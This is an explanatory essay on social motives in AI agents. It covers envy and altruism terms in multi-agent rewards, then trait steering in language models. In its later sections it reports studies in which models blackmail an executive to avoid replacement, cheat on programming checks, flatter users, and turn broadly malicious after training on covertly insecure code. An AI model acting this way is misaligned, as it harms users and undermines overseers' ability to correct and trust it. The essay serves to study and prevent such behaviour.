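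An agent has a target angle, θ, and receives

own reward − k × |θ − angle|

where k sets how much the target matters. A θ of 0° represents selfishness, 45° a preference for equal rewards, and 90° complete altruism. For example, if an agent gets 4 and the others average 3, the angle is about 37°. An agent with a θ of 45° then loses points for being 8° away from its target.

It would lose the same amount if it had 3 and the others averaged 4, because the angle would be about 53°. A designer who uses this dial therefore can't remove envy and keep guilt. Hughes and colleagues could separate the two only because their experiment gave each its own term.

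McKee and colleagues trained groups of agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest, and scored equality from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Group | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
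| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups of complete altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent aimed for the others to have the apples, but someone still had to eat them, so most of the altruists worked for the group and a few collected nearly all the reward. In Cleanup, mixed groups with a high average level of altruism earned more and divided it more equally. Maximizing one good motive was therefore not the best design, which is close to what Agar feared about moral enhancement.

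The formula also gives an agent set to 0°, which is meant to represent selfishness, a slight preference for the others to get less. The agent is exactly on target only when they get nothing. If it has 4 and the others fall from 3 to 1, the angle drops from 37° to 14° and the agent loses fewer points. With the k of 0.2 that McKee and colleagues used in Harvest, and angles in radians, the difference is only about 0.08 of an apple.

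*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes an openly competitive orientation, which aims to maximise the difference between one's own outcome and other people's. McKee and colleagues tested only angles between 0° and 90°, which excluded this orientation.

### How people saw the agents

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a game called Coins with agents set to 0° or 45°. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Only the 45° agents learned during training to leave the other player's coins alone.

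People rated the 45° agents as much warmer. In the last of three studies, participants chose whether to play a second round with the same agent or alone, and those who had rated the agent as warmer were more likely to play with it again (odds ratio 2.1). Warmth and competence ratings together predicted this choice better than participants' scores did. In the first two studies, participants also tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, which the researchers had not expected.

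Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the 45° agents, while others thought the 0° agents hated them. One described an agent as "hateful and mean" and wanted to erase it from the game. But the agent gained a point for each coin it took, and selfish agents in earlier studies of Coins had behaved in much the same way. The participants' losses were probably only a by-product of the agent's gain.

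Changing the rewards would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the agent lost 1 point for taking the other player's coin instead of earning 1. A selfish agent would learn to stop. An agent that was behind and had an envy term with α above 1 would still take the coin, because it would lose 1 point but reduce the gap by 1. Only the second agent would be spiteful, although both would have seemed equally hostile under the original rules.

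### When the behaviour comes back

Deleting a term from the reward removes one reason for a behaviour, but the agent may have others. Suppose two agents share an orchard where each apple is worth 1 point, and one agent can give up 1 point to fine the other 50 and drive it away for a while. If this leaves 8 more apples for the first agent, it gains 7 points overall, even with no envy term in its reward. A designer who deleted the envy term to stop the fines would therefore see them return.

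Whether an agent gains by fining another depends on who gets the extra apples. In a group of five, the four remaining agents might share the 8 apples equally. The agent that imposed the fine would then get only 2 of them, for a gain of 1 point after subtracting what it spent on the fine. If the fine freed only 3 apples, that agent would lose points by imposing it.

In these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was mostly absent. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, agents without social terms did not remove a richer player's apples, because they had nothing to gain. The 0° agents trained by McKee and colleagues fined one another often at first, but soon learned to stop. In Coins, an agent can keep harming others because it benefits from doing so, but the harm is a side effect. It would be stronger evidence if an agent without envy learned to hold a rival back because it benefited from the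 rival's absence.

The results may also be less reassuring for more capable agents. Hughes and colleagues think the envy term helped partly because their agents were bad at connecting their actions with consequences much later. The term gave them an immediate reason to fine an agent that was taking too much. An agent with more foresight might work out for itself that fines would protect apples it could eat later. It would then impose the same useful fines without the envy term, and it might also discover harmful uses for them.

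Adding concern for the rival may be a better remedy than removing envy. In the example with two agents, the rival loses 50 points from the fine and perhaps another 8 in apples. If the first agent gives the rival's welfare a weight of w, fining the rival is worth 7 − 58w points to the first agent, so any w above about 0.12 is enough to prevent the fine. But this protection depends on the payoffs. If driving the rival away were worth 100 points instead of 7, even an agent with a w of 1 would do it.

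### Emotions that nobody wrote

Some emotional states might arise even if no term in the reward corresponds to them. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something satisfies or frustrates one motive, it can disturb the processes that serve other motives. As Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, later explained, the argument runs roughly as follows:

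1. An intelligent robot has limited resources and lives in a world that changes quickly.
2. It therefore needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something urgent happens.
3. The mechanism that interrupts it often has to be fast, and so can't be very intelligent.
4. It is therefore possible for one process to disrupt another in the way that happens when people are emotional.

Sloman and Croucher claimed that the mechanisms robots need would make emotional states possible as a side effect. Sloman complains that many readers misread this as a claim that robots need emotions.

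Suppose a designer builds an agent that is attached to Beth and deletes any reward term for jealousy. When Clare starts to take up Beth's time, the agent's general alarm may still interrupt its other work and keep drawing its attention back to Clare. If a new job that took Beth away as often would disturb the agent just as much, then the agent has attachment and an alarm rather than jealousy, even though its behavior might look jealous. To remove the disturbance, the designer would have to weaken the attachment or the alarm, and the agent may need the alarm for other emergencies.

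The argument doesn't imply that the agent would be hostile to Clare. A robot that stops work because its battery is low has been interrupted in a similar way. Whether an interruption leads to hostility depends on the robot's other motives and on what it can gain. Sloman does warn that emotions such as jealousy and vengefulness are often long-lasting dispositions that surface only occasionally, for instance after a reminder, so a short test could easily miss them.

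### How training could produce spite

An agent might also acquire a real preference for harming others, even though nobody put one in its reward. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. An agent that punishes cheats only to deter them is not spiteful by this definition, but one that values revenge in itself is. They describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference:

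- Spite makes threats credible, so others give in, as in Frank's account of anger.
- Harming others directly improves the agent's score.
- The agent learns from people who are spiteful, or who seem to be.
- The agent learns something useful in training and applies it wrongly elsewhere.

The second could happen if designers keep whichever agent does best in a group. Suppose one agent has 10 points, its rival has 12, and the first can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 5. If it does, it wins 9 to 7, and the designers select it. If they had judged each agent by its own score, giving up the point would have counted against it. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend selecting on absolute performance and replacing some contests that only one side can win. They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data.

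The fourth is harder to prevent. A group of agents may all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as nobody cheats, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. The first betrayal after training could then provoke a response far harsher than deterrence requires.

Macé and colleagues didn't test these theoretical arguments in experiments. They are also unsure whether designers could reliably influence the goals of an agent whose training had already gone wrong in other ways. Removing spite carries some risk too, because others may offer worse terms to an agent they think won't retaliate. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful an agent is.

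A reader's comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that spite in AI systems might come with other unpleasant traits, as it tends to in people. There is no reason to expect this in an agent with a hand-written reward unless the designer also includes those traits. It is more plausible in an agent that learns its preferences, because the same training could encourage several unpleasant traits at once. For example, selecting agents for beating their rivals might favour deceit as well as spite, and removing the spite afterwards would not necessarily remove the deceit.

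## Social traits in language models

A language model acquires its social behaviour through training. It first learns to predict text that people have written, and its developer then trains it further to answer users as a helpful assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a model predicts people's writing better if it represents their emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. If they are right, the assistant's traits may occur in the same combinations that people show or describe in their writing. Devoted lovers in fiction are often jealous, for example, so training a model to be more devoted might also make it more possessive.

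A language model may acquire only an expressed trait, a way of writing that readers would call warm, jealous or spiteful, just as an actor can play Iago without wishing anyone harm. A motive should also affect what the model does. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered models towards or away from traits such as altruism and forgiveness while the models played strategic games. What the models said sometimes differed from how they played, much as people's accounts of their own kindness did not correspond to their altruism in the ReSource project.

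### How to find a trait direction

At each of its layers, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call its activity. They can look for a trait in this activity as follows:

1. Collect responses that show the trait and similar responses that don't.
2. Record the model's activity at one layer for each response.
3. Average the activity over each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

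The result is the trait direction, w. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (7, 4) for flattering responses and (3, 4) for the others. The direction for flattery would then be (4, 0). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of w to its activity, h, while it is writing:

new h = h + α × w

A positive α should make the model more flattering and a negative α less so. Chen and colleagues automated this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits including sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and hallucination (making things up).

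The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets, so if the flattering responses are also longer, w will partly represent length. Likewise, if "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, one direction can shift them all even when each also has its own direction. A developer who found that one direction lowered both flattery and agreement therefore couldn't conclude that the two were one trait.

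### Removing the overlap

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the directions for flattery and warmth each have a length of 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. We can choose coordinates so that warmth is (1, 0) and flattery is (0.6, 0.8). Moving 5 units against flattery changes the model's activity by (−3, −4), so warmth falls by 3.

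To protect warmth, we can subtract its overlap from the flattery direction. This leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after we restore its length to 1. Moving 5 units against this new direction leaves warmth unchanged, but lowers flattery by only 5 × 0.8 = 4. Lowering flattery by the full 5 would take 6.25 units. The distance needed rises steeply as the directions get closer. With a cosine of 0.99, it would be about 35 units, and moving that far might disturb much else in the model.

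Even a perfect correction protects warmth only at the layer where we make it. Later layers process the activity further, and they don't just add and subtract. Suppose a later layer computes the warmth of the model's reply as

max(0, flattery + warmth − 4)

If flattery starts at 5 and warmth at 3, the reply's warmth is 4. Our edit lowers flattery to 1 and leaves warmth at 3, which reduces the reply's warmth to 0, even though the edit did what we intended at the layer where we made it.

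In real models, the overlap between two traits' directions also changes from layer to layer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared the directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with a user who is right. In one model, the cosine between them was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, but the directions partly converged again from layer 30. An edit that separates two traits in the middle layers may therefore not keep them separate in later ones.

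### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several. They gave models simple sums and factual questions, some with a claim from the user, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so not knowing the answer couldn't explain why a model agreed with a false claim. They then steered three behaviours: sycophantic agreement with false claims, genuine agreement with true ones, and exaggerated praise of the user.

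| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: change in that behaviour | Qwen3-30B: largest change in another | Llama-3.1-8B: change in that behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B: largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are in percentage points, averaged over all the layers where the researchers applied steering. Steering was clearly selective at 11 to 63 per cent of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour.

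There is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. Before steering, the models rarely praised anyone or agreed with false claims, so both behaviours had room to rise. When the researchers increased one, the other rose little.

The results in the table are weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single mechanism controlled all agreement, strengthening it would therefore increase agreement only with false claims, and weakening it would reduce agreement with true claims but barely change agreement with false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues increased agreement with false claims and reduced agreement with true ones, so a single mechanism could have produced the same pattern.

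The test on harder questions is more informative, because the model agreed with misinformation in about half of its answers before steering. On these questions, steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. So the two kinds of agreement are probably partly separable, but less cleanly than the table suggests.

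Praise may also be harder to separate from agreement in ordinary conversations. In these experiments, the praise was aimed at the user, as in "You are fantastic". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. Telling someone that their weak essay is brilliant both praises the essay and agrees with their hope that it is good.

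*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models may have the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict. A treatment that works on one might not work on the other.

### What else changes when a trait does

Other researchers have steered one personality trait and measured the others. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, and that the effect on carelessness was 18 per cent as large as the effect on nervousness. Someone who wanted a small change in nervousness could probably tolerate that side effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two combined traits interfered destructively only if steering could readily change both. Traits that came naturally to the model kept the combination stable.

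*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a much less selective result. The researchers found directions for five traits in a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. All five mainly made the model act more on its own. The direction for persistence changed autonomy about 2.5 times as much as it changed persistence, and the direction for judging risk changed autonomy about 3.2 times as much as it changed risk judgment. Even the direction for deference made the model defer less, with questions to the user falling from 78 per cent of its actions to 16 per cent.

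This resembles the general factors that psychologists find in human personality, and it calls for the same caution. The traits may share a cause inside the model, or the examples used to find the five directions may all have differed in how much initiative they showed. The directions also had different effects. The autonomy direction led the model to run code, while the tool-use direction led it to search the web almost compulsively.

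Steering can also change how well a model performs. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared high and low settings of the Big Five personality traits. The difference in performance averaged about 12 per cent for openness, 8 per cent for agreeableness and 4 per cent for neuroticism. The direction of the effect was less consistent across models and tasks for agreeableness, the most obviously social of the five, than for openness.

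### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be friendly may also make it agree with people when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took about 1,600 real conversations between people and a chatbot and used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and leave the facts unchanged (2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

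The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. The warm training had therefore not simply made the models less capable, and a developer who relied on the standard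 tests would have missed the problem.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar trade-off by steering Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 along a direction for "loving". Steering towards it made the model more sycophantic, and steering away made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model disagreed politely. It called the paintings a gift when steered towards "loving" and disagreed bluntly when steered away.

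Adjusting only this direction therefore changes warmth and sycophancy together. But the unsteered reply was both kind and accurate, which suggests that ordinary training can combine the two better than steering along a single direction can. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the connection between warmth and sycophancy from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. It could also come from human raters who prefer warm answers to accurate ones during training. In either case, different training examples might weaken the connection. The rewritten replies kept the original facts, but few of them may have had to contradict a user. Training a model on replies that warmly correct people's mistakes would show whether its errors still rose.

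These models gained a warm style of expression. A friend who cared about someone's health would correct a dangerous belief about medicine, even if that person was sad. The experiment therefore shows that a warm style can lead to more agreement, but not that compassion does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model sometimes gave malicious advice and said that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

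The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered. One explanation is that the model had already learned some representation of a malicious character from human writing, and that becoming more like this character was an easy way to produce the code. The model would then have taken on the character's other unpleasant traits too. Yudkowsky thought an AI would have this kind of resentment or ill will only if programmers wrote it in.

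Inoculation prompting tries to prevent a trait from spreading in this way. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and then removed that instruction. If the instruction already makes the model behave maliciously, there is less pressure during training to change how the model behaves without it.

The inoculated model did not show emergent misalignment when it was given no instruction or was told to be helpful and honest. Telling the model that it was evil brought the misalignment back fairly easily. Instructions about writing code, even "You write secure code," also brought some of it back. The model could therefore still behave maliciously, much as a person can be prone to jealousy before meeting a rival.

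In a second 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues tested how selective the method is. They trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief, and asked for brevity during training so that the model would not learn it as a habit. The model became almost as playful as one trained in the usual way, but picked up almost none of the brevity. The method clearly separated two expressed traits that always occurred together in training. But brevity and playfulness have little to do with each other, and more closely related traits, such as affection and possessiveness, may be harder to separate.

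The method also requires an instruction that produces the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to produce harmful traits, perhaps because the models refuse them. The researchers tried ten versions of one instruction, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". They propose replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights.

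Preventative steering applies the same idea to trait directions. Researchers add the direction for an unwanted trait during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn the trait, and remove the direction afterwards. Chen and Arditi (2025) recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also changed how often three models complied with harmful requests. They trained the models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, with and without steering.

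| Model | Hallucination: harmful requests that succeeded | Sycophancy: harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% without steering, 22% with | 8% without steering, 12% with |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% without steering, 4% with | 20% without steering, 14% with |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% without steering, 6% with | 48% without steering, 48% with |

Steering against hallucination changed the three models' refusals far more than their hallucination rates, which stayed at 70 per cent or more. MMLU scores moved by only about 2 points. The change in refusals was welcome in this case, but someone who measured only hallucination and MMLU scores would have missed it. Steering against sycophancy had small effects, and their direction varied between safety tests.

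These results don't prove that hallucination and refusal share a mechanism. The hallucination data seem to have made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests, and the steering may have prevented some of this damage. Tang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

All three of their models date from 2024. Steering requires access to a model's internal activity. Companies rarely give outsiders that access for their best models, so most of these replications used smaller or older open models. The main exception is Anthropic's work on its own model.

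### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "jealous" and "spiteful". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

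Similar emotions had similar directions, and the directions differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. The directions responded to meaning as well as to words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, activity along the "terrified" direction rose if the dose was dangerous, even though the user sounded cheerful.

The researchers then steered the model along these directions while testing its conduct, changing its activity by only about 5 per cent of its usual size. In one test, the model played an office assistant about to be replaced. It had discovered that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. In another, the model had to write a program that couldn't honestly pass all its checks, so it could either admit this or cheat.

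| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on one programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised that it was in a test.

Steering the model towards "calm" also made it more sycophantic. Steering it away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often and with fewer moral reservations. As critics of moral enhancement feared, weakening an unpleasant emotion removed some of the restraint that came with it. These results are a reason not to make a model as calm as possible.

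A little anger made blackmail more common. With a lot of anger, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which harmed the executive but lost the only means of changing his mind. This looks like spite, since the model gave up an advantage to hurt someone. Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger had disrupted the model's planning, in which case it may not have taken the loss into account at all.

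These experiments changed what the model did, so the directions affect more than its style. In the programming task, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even when the model's writing didn't sound desperate. A developer who monitored only the emotion expressed in the writing would have missed the cause.

But the directions mostly track whichever emotion matters to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the user, the assistant and characters in stories, so they are not motives either. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that continuously represented a character's emotional state and found no convincing evidence of it. The model might still have a lasting tendency to become desperate in certain situations, just as someone can have a jealous disposition without feeling jealous at the moment. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

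After the model had learned from human text, Anthropic's further training also changed activity along several emotion directions together. In situations that tested the assistant, such as hostile or flattering messages, activity fell along the directions for "spiteful", "obstinate", "playful" and "enthusiastic", and rose along those for "gloomy" and "brooding". Perhaps the training favoured restraint in general, which reduced playfulness along with spite. Nobody tried to lower one and keep the other, so this doesn't show that they are inseparable.

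In one of these tests, a user said that they had stopped talking to most people because only the model understood them. The training reduced activity along the "jealous" direction, and the trained model's reply plainly expressed worry about the user's isolation.

### A companion told to be jealous

A developer can also instruct a model to act jealous. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok for paying users, as Engadget reported in *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025). One of them, Ani, was a flirtatious, anime-style young woman. A blogger published what appear to be her instructions as *xAI Ani System Prompt*. They describe her as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship, who expects undivided adoration. She is supposed to shout expletives when she feels jealous.

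The text did not come from xAI, so it may be incomplete or inaccurate. An independent wiki page, *Grok Companion Ani*, describes Ani similarly, but it may have drawn on the same text. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok revealed the instructions for several of its characters, and quoted those for a conspiracy theorist character.

If the instructions are genuine, someone deliberately wrote Ani's jealousy in a few sentences and could presumably weaken it by deleting them. It would be the easiest to remove of the kinds of jealousy discussed here, but it is also the least certain to be a motive. The instructions specify how the model should talk when a rival comes up, but they do not create a relationship it could lose. The same model can also play a conspiracy theorist for the next user.

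Deleting the sentences about jealousy might not remove all of it. The instructions would still ask for a girlfriend who is madly in love, codependent and hungry for adoration, and a model trained on thousands of stories about such people might add the jealousy anyway. Researchers could test this by giving the same model three sets of instructions: one with love and jealousy, one with love alone, and one with love and a statement that she is glad when the user has other friends. A user would then mention a new friend, and the researchers would compare the replies. If the replies under the second set were as jealous as those under the first, the model would have learned to associate love with jealousy. If the replies under the third set were affectionate without being jealous, one sentence would be enough to separate the two, at least in what the model expresses.

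The researchers would have to let the companion act to test whether it has a jealous motive. Suppose it manages the user's messages, and the new friend sends a dinner invitation. A companion that complains about the friend but delivers the invitation has expressed jealousy. Deleting the invitation after claiming to be delighted would be better evidence of a jealous motive, especially if the companion also deletes invitations from other friends but not from the user's dentist. The complaints alone could still harm a lonely user, who might give up the friend to avoid upsetting the companion.
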